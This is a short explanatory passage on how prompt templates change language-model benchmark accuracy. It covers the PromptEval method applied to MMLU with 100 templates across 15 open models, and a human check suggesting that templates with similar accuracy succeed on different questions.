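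The PromptEval researchers applied their method to three benchmarks and tested 15 open models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with 100 templates. Such estimates are useful for showing how much average accuracy varies across prompts. The simple model above would be less reliable for individual questions, because it assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, templates with nearly the same accuracy could still succeed on different questions, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.
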